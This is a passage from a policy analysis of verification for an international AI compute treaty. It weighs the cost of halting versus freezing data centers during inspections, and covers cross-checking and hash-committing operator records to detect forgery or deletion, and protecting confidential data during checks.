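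Baker and colleagues discuss a similar measure, "precautionary pauses", in which inspectors demand that a country turn off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. A pause would give assurance that no violation was continuing on the declared clusters, but the economic cost could be high. They would reserve pauses for extreme cases, after milder steps such as asking for clarification or inspecting the suspicious site more intensively.

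### The case for stopping the machines

The argument for a halt is that running jobs overwrite evidence, a prohibited run would keep advancing, and nobody can keep records safely while the systems are in use.

Running jobs overwrite evidence mostly because someone has set the software to delete old files. Suspending deletion would prevent most of these losses, while halting the jobs may not prevent any. In the example of the run that ended ten days before the request, every loss during the access window came from a nightly clean-up script, an age limit or a weekly log rotation. These all run on timers that continue when the chips are idle, so a halt alone would have saved nothing. A halt could even cause a loss, because Slurm by default empties a job's output file when the job starts again.

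A halt has one real advantage, which is that it stops jobs from overwriting deleted files. Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so specialists can sometimes recover the contents until new data replaces them. A job that writes 14 TB every half hour could destroy what remains of an earlier run's checkpoints. The chance of recovery is small, though, because many solid-state drives erase freed space soon after a deletion and large storage systems scatter each file across many drives. The operator could also protect the remains without a halt by saving new files to other drives.

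The concern about a run in progress is more serious, though how much another day matters depends on the run. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a day would complete only about 3% of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. But a run there could pass the post-training limit in less than an hour, and only a halt would prevent that. If the run finished before the request, there would be no run to halt, and halting other jobs wouldn't keep the finished model in the building, because the storage servers could still send it out.

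Keeping records safe is the weakest reason for a halt. Staff can copy most logs and databases from a running system. A dishonest administrator is a greater danger, but idling the chips wouldn't stop one from deleting a log, because the storage and management servers have to stay on to keep the records available and the administrator can still log in to them. Requiring a second person to approve each command would address that risk more directly.

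Cutting power to the whole building would lock the administrator out, but it would also erase the evidence in memory, so even a halt should leave the servers switched on.

### A formula for the cost

The direct cost of a halt is:

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × (halt time + restart time + lost work)

A run loses almost no work if the operator saves a checkpoint just before stopping it. After an abrupt stop, the run has to restart from its last regular checkpoint. The stop could come at any moment between saves, so the run loses half an interval of work on average, or 15 minutes if it saves every half hour.

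EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists hourly prices of $2.95 for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200 on November 28, 2026. The table assumes 100,000 chips and one hour to restart.

| Part of the cost | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour halt | $7.08 million | $22.8 million |
| One-hour restart | $0.30 million | $0.95 million |
| Work lost in an abrupt stop | $0.07 million | $0.24 million |
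| Total | $7.45 million | $24.0 million |

The H100 price agrees fairly well with other measures. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October transaction index of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, the 24-hour halt would cost $6.6 million and $8.5 million, respectively. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows that the H100 price fell from $6.62 in late 2023 to about $2.80 in mid-2025, then changed little through March 2026.

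The B200 price is much less certain. SemiAnalysis lists it at $3.68 an hour for April 2026, less than half of EconoTimes' November figure. Prices may have risen sharply in between, or the two figures may cover different kinds of rental. At $3.68, halting 100,000 B200s for a day would cost $8.8 million instead of $22.8 million.

Rental prices are only a rough guide to what an operator would lose. Chips that would have stood idle anyway cost nothing to halt. A halt also saves some electricity, worth about $150,000 a day at the H100 site if power costs $80 per megawatt-hour. But the formula leaves out the cost of releasing a product late or breaking a contract, either of which could exceed the rent.

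A halt might also last longer than the access window, because inspectors will need time on site before they can clear it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 84 hours for a challenge inspection, unless the inspected state agrees to more. A halt covering a 24-hour wait and an 84-hour inspection would cost the H100 site about $32 million.

The draft allows 20 inspections in a country each year. If all of them led to one-day halts at sites of this size, the country would lose nearly $150 million in computing time, even if inspectors found no violations. A rival could request inspections partly to slow a competitor down, and council members might then hesitate to approve even well-founded requests. Compensating operators whom the inspectors cleared would reduce the problem, especially if the money came from parties that had requested inspections without good grounds.

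### How long large runs take to restart

Large training runs already stop and restart often, so an ordered halt wouldn't require any unusual procedure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Meta still kept effective training time above 90%, so it lost less than 130 hours in total, or under 19 minutes per interruption on average. ByteDance's ByteRobust system kept 97% of the time productive over three months on 9,600 chips.

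Before training can resume, the scheduler has to allocate machines, the chips have to set up communication with one another, and each program has to load its part of the model. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that loading can't begin until the communication works. Loading takes tens of seconds, but a standard NVIDIA library can take 1,000 seconds (about 17 minutes) to set up communication on 2,048 chips.

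Other systems restart faster. *MoFa* (2025) gives average recovery times of 141, 262 and 307 seconds for three kinds of fault on a cluster with thousands of chips. The average weighted by how often each kind occurred is just under four minutes. For jobs on about 100,000 chips, *PHOENIX* cites a stall of roughly ten minutes per recovery and a checkpoint every 100 steps of 20 seconds each, or every 33 minutes, which is close to the half-hourly interval assumed above. With a failure every 18 minutes, such a job would stop about 80 times a day, and an ordered halt would add one much longer stop.

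The slowest starts take closer to an hour. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) measured 51 minutes before a job on 128 H100s began useful training. Thirty of those minutes went to compiling, or translating the program into efficient instructions for the chips. The job trained a recommendation model, which restarts more often than a language model. A restart on machines that were still warm could skip some of the steps. The 33 minutes of data loading on Lablup's Korean cluster fall in between.

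*BootSeer* (2025), which covers more than 28,000 training jobs from one week, reports that start-up time was once negligible but now wastes significant resources. But all these figures come from restarting individual jobs, usually at sites where the other machines were still running. After a full halt, many jobs would restart together and compete for the same storage. If the operator had switched the servers off, staff would also have to boot and test them. One hour is therefore a guess for a whole site, but each extra ten minutes adds only about $49,000, or 0.7% of the cost of a one-day halt at the H100 site.

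### What happens to inference customers

A training team that loses a day can continue from its checkpoint the next day, but a company that uses the site to answer customers' questions can't make up a lost day that way, because its customers needed the answers when they asked.

Other sites can take over the requests only if they have enough spare capacity. Suppose a chatbot runs on five equal sites, each at 75% of capacity. If one halts, the other four can handle its traffic by running at about 94%. But if all five were already at 85%, the remaining four would have to run at about 106%, so some users would get slow answers or none.

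The company could rent more chips, but that may be hard at a day's notice. SemiAnalysis' price history lists shorter H100 rentals as sold out from February to April 2026. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Even if chips were available, the company would have to copy its models to the new site and test them. Contracts or local laws may also require some customers' data to stay in a particular country. A hospital whose only copy of a specialized model ran at the halted site could lose access until the halt ended.

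Stopping inference would also do little to enforce the treaty, which lets existing models keep serving users. One compromise is to halt training and leave inference running, but reinforcement learning complicates this because most of the chips in a run like Beam's do inference. Stopping only the chips that update the model would keep it from changing, but the others could still generate attempts at tasks for later training. A halt on training should therefore cover the inference servers that supply it, and the operator should save all finished attempts before shutting those servers down.

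### Why a sudden stop is hard on the power grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. If a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, supply briefly exceeds demand and the generators speed up slightly, which raises the grid's frequency. Voltage near the site usually rises too, because the lines carry less current. Automatic controls can correct small changes, but a large change may cause protective equipment to disconnect generators or other customers.

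In July 2024, a fault in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. Frequency and voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. Two years later, a drop in Dominion Energy's area was more than twice as large.

Halting one site would usually remove much less load. At about one kilowatt per chip, 100,000 H100s draw about 100 megawatts. If the idle servers kept drawing 20 megawatts, halting every job would remove 80. A large grid could probably absorb that, but a sudden stop could cause trouble if the grid were small or weak, if the site were ten times the size, or if the agency halted several sites in one region together.

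Reducing the load gradually would avoid most of this risk. If the operator removed 10 megawatts every five minutes, the site would reach the idle level in eight steps over 35 minutes. That is easy at a site with many separate jobs. A large training job is harder to stop in stages, because switching off one rack usually stops the whole job. The operator could instead lower the power limit of every chip step by step, save a checkpoint, and then end the job. Batteries could smooth out the final drop.

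The operator should warn the grid company beforehand and bring the load back gradually afterward. A gradual stop lets a prohibited run continue for about another half hour, but that makes little difference when the wait is already a day.

### What it would cost to keep everything instead

Checkpoints take up far more space than any other record of a training run. A run that saves a full 14 TB checkpoint every half hour produces 48 a day, or 672 TB. The training program would write these files anyway, so keeping them requires more disk space but doesn't slow the chips.

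Baker and colleagues price storage using a 2 TB solid-state drive that cost $90 in 2024. At that price, the 336 drives needed for a day's checkpoints would cost about $30,000. Hard drives may be cheaper, at roughly €18 per terabyte according to the figures in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which would reduce the total to about €12,000.

Both estimates are probably too low for a real data center because they leave out servers, spare copies and installation, and drive prices may have risen since 2024. But even at ten times the solid-state price, storage would cost $300,000 a day, about 4% of the cost of a halt at the H100 site. At the original price, the same amount would cover ten runs of this size, which is more runs than 100,000 chips are likely to be training at once.

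Space could run out before money does, because nobody can install hundreds of drives in the first hour of a freeze. The time until the storage is full is:

days until full = free space / (checkpoint size × saves per day)

A 10-petabyte storage system that is 80% full has 2 petabytes free, enough for just under three days of checkpoints. That easily covers a 24-hour access window. A one-day wait followed by an 84-hour inspection would need about 3 petabytes, so the operator would have to add storage or delete data.

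If the disks fill up, the training program can't save its progress and may crash, turning the freeze into an unplanned halt. A treaty should therefore set a rule for which checkpoints to delete before the disks fill. For example, keeping one pair of consecutive checkpoints every six hours for reruns would use 112 TB a day, and the same 2 petabytes would last nearly 18 days.

Keeping the prompts and answers from an inference service would be even cheaper in proportion. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds on the order of 0.01% or less to the cost of inference. They compare the cost of storing data for a month with the cost of processing it with a 70-billion-parameter model on an H100, assuming that the chip rents for $2 an hour and never waits for data. With those inputs, storage costs nearly 0.02% as much as processing, or about 0.013% at the November 2026 rental price.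 For 100,000 H100s serving users all day, storing that day's data for a month would cost less than $1,000.

The estimate covers only text-like data and a fairly large model, so recording a service that generates video with a small model might cost more. Privacy is a stronger objection than cost, as it is for flow records, and some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep their conversations.

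### Options between a freeze and a full halt

A treaty could require the operator to stop part of the site, or to save the evidence before stopping anything. The table compares the cost of four options for one day at a site with 100,000 H100s, where the suspected job uses 20,000 of them.

| Option | What keeps running | Approximate cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend deletion only | Everything | $30,000 for storage | A prohibited run can continue |
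| Save and halt the suspected job | The other 80,000 chips | $1.5 million | The operator may stop the wrong job |
| Save a last checkpoint, then halt every job | Storage and management servers | $7.4 million | Customers lose service |
| Cut the power | Nothing | $7.45 million | Evidence in memory disappears |

To halt only the suspected job, someone has to identify it before the inspectors arrive. The request might name a project or a group of servers. If it doesn't, a rule based on size would leave less to the operator's judgment. About 3,000 H100s can reach the post-training limit in a day, so the order could cover every training job that uses at least that many. An operator could evade the rule by splitting a run into smaller jobs or labeling it as inference. The halted chips should also stay idle, since a new job could overwrite files on their servers or be the old run under another name.

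A partial halt is harder to check from outside than a full one. An ordinary building meter can show that a 100-megawatt site has fallen to its idle level, as long as the site isn't hiding some of its demand with generators or batteries. After a partial halt, the meter can't show that the remaining 80,000 chips are doing only inference. A faster meter, like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated, could help, though it might miss reinforcement learning.

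Restricting the network might stop large training runs without stopping the chips. Article VII of the draft in If Anyone Builds It lets the agency limit the bandwidth between chips at declared sites, so that they can do permitted inference but not prohibited training. During an access window, the operator could slow the links between servers but not those inside each server. A model that fits on one server could keep answering questions, while a training job across thousands of chips would slow drastically. Inference services that spread one model over many servers would also slow down, and the operator would have to save the original switch settings as evidence. The procedure should be tested before it is used in an inspection.

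Whether a full halt is worth the cost depends on how likely it is that a prohibited run is still under way and how much harm another day of it could do. If the chance is 5%, the agency would spend about $150 million on halts for every run it interrupted. The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* is based on the belief that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone, and on that view the price is low. Someone who thinks one more day of training would rarely change the outcome has good reason to wait for the inspectors, who could still stop the run when they arrive.

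A treaty could also allow stronger measures as evidence accumulates. The operator would have to stop deleting data at the first formal notice, and a fast power meter would be installed if the site didn't have one. If the meter or the scheduler's records then pointed to a large undeclared training run, the agency could order the operator to save a checkpoint and halt that job without waiting for the inspectors. This would limit the cost to innocent operators, but it would give little protection against a run short enough to finish before anyone recognized it.

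## Forged, missing and confidential records

The operator under suspicion makes and stores nearly all the records that a freeze would protect. Its administrators run the scheduler database, the monitoring system and the routers, so they could change what those systems hold. Cankaya designs for a harder case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together to deceive the inspectors. A freeze makes tampering a breach but doesn't prevent it, so inspectors still have to check whether the records they receive are genuine and complete.

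### Forgery, selection, deletion and honest loss

A forged record contains false information, such as a training job labeled as inference. Under selective preservation, every surviving record is genuine, but the operator has kept those that show permitted work and let the others expire. In deliberate deletion, the operator removes a record because of what it shows. Honest loss has an ordinary cause, such as a failed disk, a log that reached its size limit or a technician's mistake.

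Inspectors can expose a forged record by finding another that contradicts it. A set that leaves out some records may contain no contradictions, so inspectors have to compare it with a total from another source, such as a cloud tenant's bill. Records deleted deliberately can leave the same gap as records lost by accident.

A copyright case in New York shows how hard these are to tell apart. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want its logs of users' ChatGPT conversations as evidence. In a July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the suit began (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also say it replaced more than a million conversations in an agreed sample of 20 million because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked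 up articles online.

An earlier accusation may have been a misunderstanding. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times claimed in 2024 that the company had destroyed data. OpenAI says the Times had itself requested a change to a machine it was using for searches, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive but did not destroy any data.

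### Cross-checking records against one another

A large job uses electricity, heats water, moves data and occupies particular chips, so a false entry in the scheduler log has to agree with several other records. An operator that relabeled a training run as inference would also have to explain the power readings, the network and storage counters, and the job's own output. If it deleted the run instead, the log would list no job for thousands of chips that were drawing full power. Altering one database is easy, but utilities, telecom carriers and chip sellers hold some of the matching records on their own computers.

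Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and its scheduler log lists 8,000 of them as running a public chatbot at full capacity for six days. At the rate Cankaya estimates for H100-class chips, they would send users about 24 gigabits a second, or 260 TB a day. Two outside organizations hold records of the same six days:

- The telecom carrier's counters show only 3 TB a day leaving the site, about 1% of the expected traffic.
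- The utility's high-speed recorder shows the site's power falling by about 2.4 megawatts and recovering every 2.5 seconds, as it would if 8,000 chips were training together.

Both records conflict with the operator's claim, but each has a possible innocent explanation. The chips could have been running inference to generate text that stayed in the building, so almost nothing was sent to users. Faulty electrical equipment or evenly timed batches of requests could have produced the cycle. If 5% of innocent sites had such low traffic, 2% had such a cycle, and the two were unrelated, only 0.1% of innocent sites would have both. But one large batch job that generated text at regular intervals could cause both, and then the figure could be close to 2%.

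The inspectors would therefore ask for the job's output and check the storage counters for regular bursts the size of a checkpoint. Even if the operator showed that it had run a batch job, the log entry about a public chatbot would still be false, and the inspectors would have good reason to check the log's other entries.

Cross-checks are best at exposing large omissions. A site drawing 10 megawatts uses 7,200 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month. A 10²⁴ FLOP run missing from the log would account for about 700 megawatt-hours, which is hard to overlook. A 10²³ FLOP post-training run would use about 70, or 1% of the total, which could easily fall within the ordinary uncertainty about how much energy the declared jobs used.

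### Ranking records by who controls them

The table lists the most independent sources first.

| Who controls the record | Examples | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Their own meters, earlier copies of the chip register | The operator may accuse them of inventing evidence |
| An organization in another country | A chip seller's invoice, flow records from a site that received data | It may have a political interest in the outcome |
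| An unrelated company in the same country | The utility's meter, the carrier's traffic counters | The government may be able to make it change them |
| A company that does business with the operator | Cloud bills, copies held by a monitoring service | The operator can often delete data from its account |
| The operator | Scheduler database, chip readings, flow records, inventory | Its own staff can change them |

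The order depends on who is under suspicion. A domestic utility's meter readings could be excellent evidence about a private company's site but much weaker evidence about a government's.

The most independent records also tend to contain the least detail. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellites and spies can reveal another state's activities in broad terms, such as its investments in chips and power, but can't reliably provide detailed knowledge of what it computes. A utility bill can likewise show that a hall was busy, but only the operator holds the records that would identify the model. Outside records are therefore most useful for testing whether the operator's more detailed records are believable.

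Employees can also contradict a false record. Baker and colleagues note that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people, any of whom might know that a declaration is untrue. They suggest letting engineers check the declarations about their own work on a computer that representatives of both sides guard without seeing the screen, so that the operator can't see which entries an engineer disputes and the inspectors can't see the operator's secrets. Interviewing employees needs no new technology, but it would fail if only a few people knew about the run and all of them were willing to lie.

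### How hash commitments work

Cross-checking two records tests only the facts they share. To detect any change the operator makes to a record, inspectors need a fingerprint of the record taken before the change.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common SHA-256 function. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that gives the same one. The string normally reveals nothing about the file's contents. But if a record has only a few possible values, an inspector could hash each of them and see which one matches. To prevent this, the operator should add a long random number to each record before hashing it.

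Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed hashing the software of military systems such as drones, so that inspectors could later check whether anyone had changed it. Cankaya applies the idea to the traffic of a data center. For ordinary logs, a similar procedure could work like this:

1. Every hour, the operator's systems close a batch of records and compute its hash.
2. The operator sends the hash to the inspectors, who note when it arrived. The records stay at the site.
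3. Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and demand the records behind them.
4. The operator loads those records into a secure computing environment, which hashes them again.
5. If the two hashes are equal, the records haven't changed since the inspectors received the first one. If the records are missing or the hashes differ, the operator has failed the check.

A year of hourly hashes for one log takes up about 280 kilobytes. Because the operator can't predict which batches the inspectors will choose, it has to keep every batch. As with chips, 59 random samples have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that altered 5% of the batches. But they have only an 8% chance of including a particular hour in a 30-day month, so inspectors should also demand the batches from any hours when other records look suspicious.

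Even uncertain detection can deter an operator that wants to keep its cheating secret. Cankaya cites a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is ten times the gain, any detection chance above 10% is enough. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one secret run would need a much stronger deterrent.

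Mittelsteadt quotes a stricter standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who wanted verification to detect a significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit of it. Checks made weeks later can't meet that standard for a three-hour run.

A matching hash proves only that a record hasn't changed. If the operator's software wrote a false entry, the hash will still match. Cankaya avoids relying on that software by having network taps compute the hashes, but the taps capture only traffic. A hash also can't restore a deleted record.

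Hash commitments cannot reveal changes made before an operator started sending them. If the operator altered its March logs in April and sent its first hashes in May, the altered logs would pass every check.

Hashes taken in the first moments of a freeze are still useful because they leave the operator little time for forgery. A convincing forgery has to be consistent across records in many systems, and an operator could spend a 24-hour access window comparing and correcting those records. If the operator had to send hashes of every listed record within the first hour, it would have to settle on one version before it knew what the utility, the carrier or its own employees would tell the inspectors, and any record it edited later would no longer match its hash.

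Hashing is fast enough for a preservation freeze. At an assumed one gigabyte a second per machine, each of the 1,250 servers at a 10,000-chip site could hash its own system journal in about four seconds. One machine would need nearly four hours to hash a 14 TB checkpoint, but 100 machines splitting the work could finish in under three minutes if the storage system could supply the data that quickly. For logs that are still growing, the operator would hash the existing entries immediately and new ones in separate batches.

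### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check shows that a record is missing or different, but not why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem, and it affects hash checks as much as reruns of training. The checks will deter nobody if operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation, false accusations will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

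Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical. Suppose the tests show that honest sites lose one hourly batch in a thousand. A site would then lose fewer than one batch a month on average. If the losses were unrelated, it would lose five or more in only about one month out of 1,100, but one failed disk could easily destroy five batches in a row.

The circumstances of a gap are usually more informative than its size. If a disk failure caused the gap, it should also appear in the server's management log and repair records, and unrelated files should be damaged. A gap would be hard to explain innocently if it covered exactly the hours of one large job, there was no sign of a fault, and a deletion command was issued after the request.

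### What inspectors should infer from a gap

A treaty could let inspectors presume that a missing record would have shown a violation, or it could require them to prove the violation from other evidence.

The argument for a presumption is that the operator controls the records and knows what was in them, while inspectors can't prove what was in a file that no longer exists. A guilty operator will delete the records of a prohibited run if the penalty for deleting them is much milder than the penalty for the run.

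The argument for further proof is that records often disappear for innocent reasons. A presumption could punish an operator for a failed disk, and a hostile government could request inspections in the hope of finding a gap. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous evidence. Missing records contributed to those mistakes, because Iraq had secretly destroyed undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991 and couldn't fully document the destruction. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly over weapons that no longer existed.

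How strongly a missing record suggests a violation depends on how often innocent operators lose the same record. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a site broke the treaty, and that a violator would delete a certain record 60% of the time. If innocent sites lose that record 30% of the time through routine deletion, finding it missing raises the chance of a violation to only 18%. If a freeze cuts innocent losses to 5%, finding it missing raises the chance to 57%. The freeze makes the missing record much stronger evidence, though 57% would still be a weak basis for a severe penalty.

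In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only after finding that a party meant to deprive its opponent of them. For other losses, the judge can order no more than is necessary to repair the harm.

The publishers suing OpenAI want the judge to find that its logs would have shown substantial copying, and to bar the company from arguing otherwise. OpenAI calls this an “end run around proving their case”, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge put off an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. Inspectors could likewise ask for other evidence about the same period before drawing conclusions from a gap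 in the records.

Baker and colleagues suggest milder steps to try before a precautionary pause, and these could also help to explain a gap in the records. A standing commission of experts could ask for clarification, and inspectors could then sample more chips or interview more staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive, so operators have a reason to keep good records. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter a country from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a serious one.

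A sensible rule would depend on when the record disappeared. If it was on the freeze's list and disappeared after the request, the operator should have to show that a genuine fault destroyed it, or supply other evidence about the same period. Otherwise, inspectors could presume a violation. If the record disappeared before the request, inspectors should have to prove a violation, unless an earlier rule required the operator to keep it.

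### Checking records without exposing secrets

Honest operators also have reasons to resist inspection. A checkpoint is a complete copy of a model, which may be the company's most valuable product. Training code reveals methods that competitors may not have, flow records reveal who the customers are, and a government site may hold military secrets.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this kind of conflict is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show others that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no arrangement does both, states keep arming even though an agreement would save them the cost. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a promise not to deploy a weapon at military bases. To let others verify it, a state would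 have to reveal where its bases are, which could make them targets in a later war.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to AI. He recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have helped distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also created opportunities for espionage. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley warns that AI could worsen this conflict between verification and secrecy, because software that finds more violations in a set of records can also infer more secrets from it.

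A freeze by itself exposes little, because the records stay with the operator and the inspectors may hold only hashes. It does leave more sensitive data in storage for a thief to target. The risk is greater when someone has to examine the records. Inspectors could begin with less sensitive ones, such as power, cooling and job records, and ask for code or checkpoints only if serious doubts remained.

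Cankaya's design would let inspectors test sensitive records without reading them. The operator would load the records into a sealed environment inside its own data center. The environment would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the clusters would run the same check, and the environment would release a result only if their results matched. The operator would receive a copy of everything that left the environment. Baker and colleagues point out that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm, so the released result would have to be very short.

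The design is still a working draft. Harack and colleagues think that with a few years of serious effort, specialized hardware and a jointly checked data center like the one proposed for reruns could make rules on data center computing verifiable. Until then, inspectors who need to examine a checkpoint might have to either see the operator's secrets or leave the checkpoint unexamined.

### Records that customers expect to disappear

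Users' conversations raise a separate problem because they belong to people who are not suspected of anything. In the copyright case, US Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang signed an *Order* (Wang, 2025) on May 13, 2025, requiring OpenAI to “preserve and segregate” all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. This applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

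OpenAI objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order conflicted with its promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. It said it kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. In June a second judge declined to overturn the order. He considered it a “permissible inference” that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

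OpenAI's duty to save new logs lasted about four and a half months, ending on September 26, 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had continued to delete logs despite the preservation order.

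Privacy measures can also ruin preserved evidence. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI applied over 19 billion redactions to the 20 million conversations before handing them over, and that Wang called the result unusable. OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January 2026. Under a freeze, the operator should keep the originals intact and remove personal details only from the copies that inspectors receive.

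The order did not affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts or answers. A freeze couldn't preserve those prompts and answers, but it could cover the service's machine records, such as which chips ran it and how many tokens they generated.

Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risks of storing sensitive data for verification. Each has a weakness in a challenge inspection.

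| Option | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Exempt customers with small amounts of data | They might not notice that a smaller model had answered them, which would free chips for hidden work |
| Let customers store their own data | A freeze would have to bind every such customer |
| Store data for only a short time, perhaps days | It may be gone before anyone requests an inspection |
| Store it encrypted in a secure building, or in the customer's own country | Inspectors may need another government's permission to examine it |
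| Store only a small random sample | The operator could manipulate the sample if it knew the selection too early |

Sampling probably suits a chatbot service best. The operator would send inspectors a hash of each finished conversation, and the inspectors would choose which conversations the operator had to keep, without seeing any of the text. If they chose one in a thousand from a service with 10 million conversations a day, the operator would keep 10,000 from each day and could delete the rest on schedule. That would be enough to test whether the chips were usually running the declared model, but it would probably miss a handful of conversations used to send out secrets.
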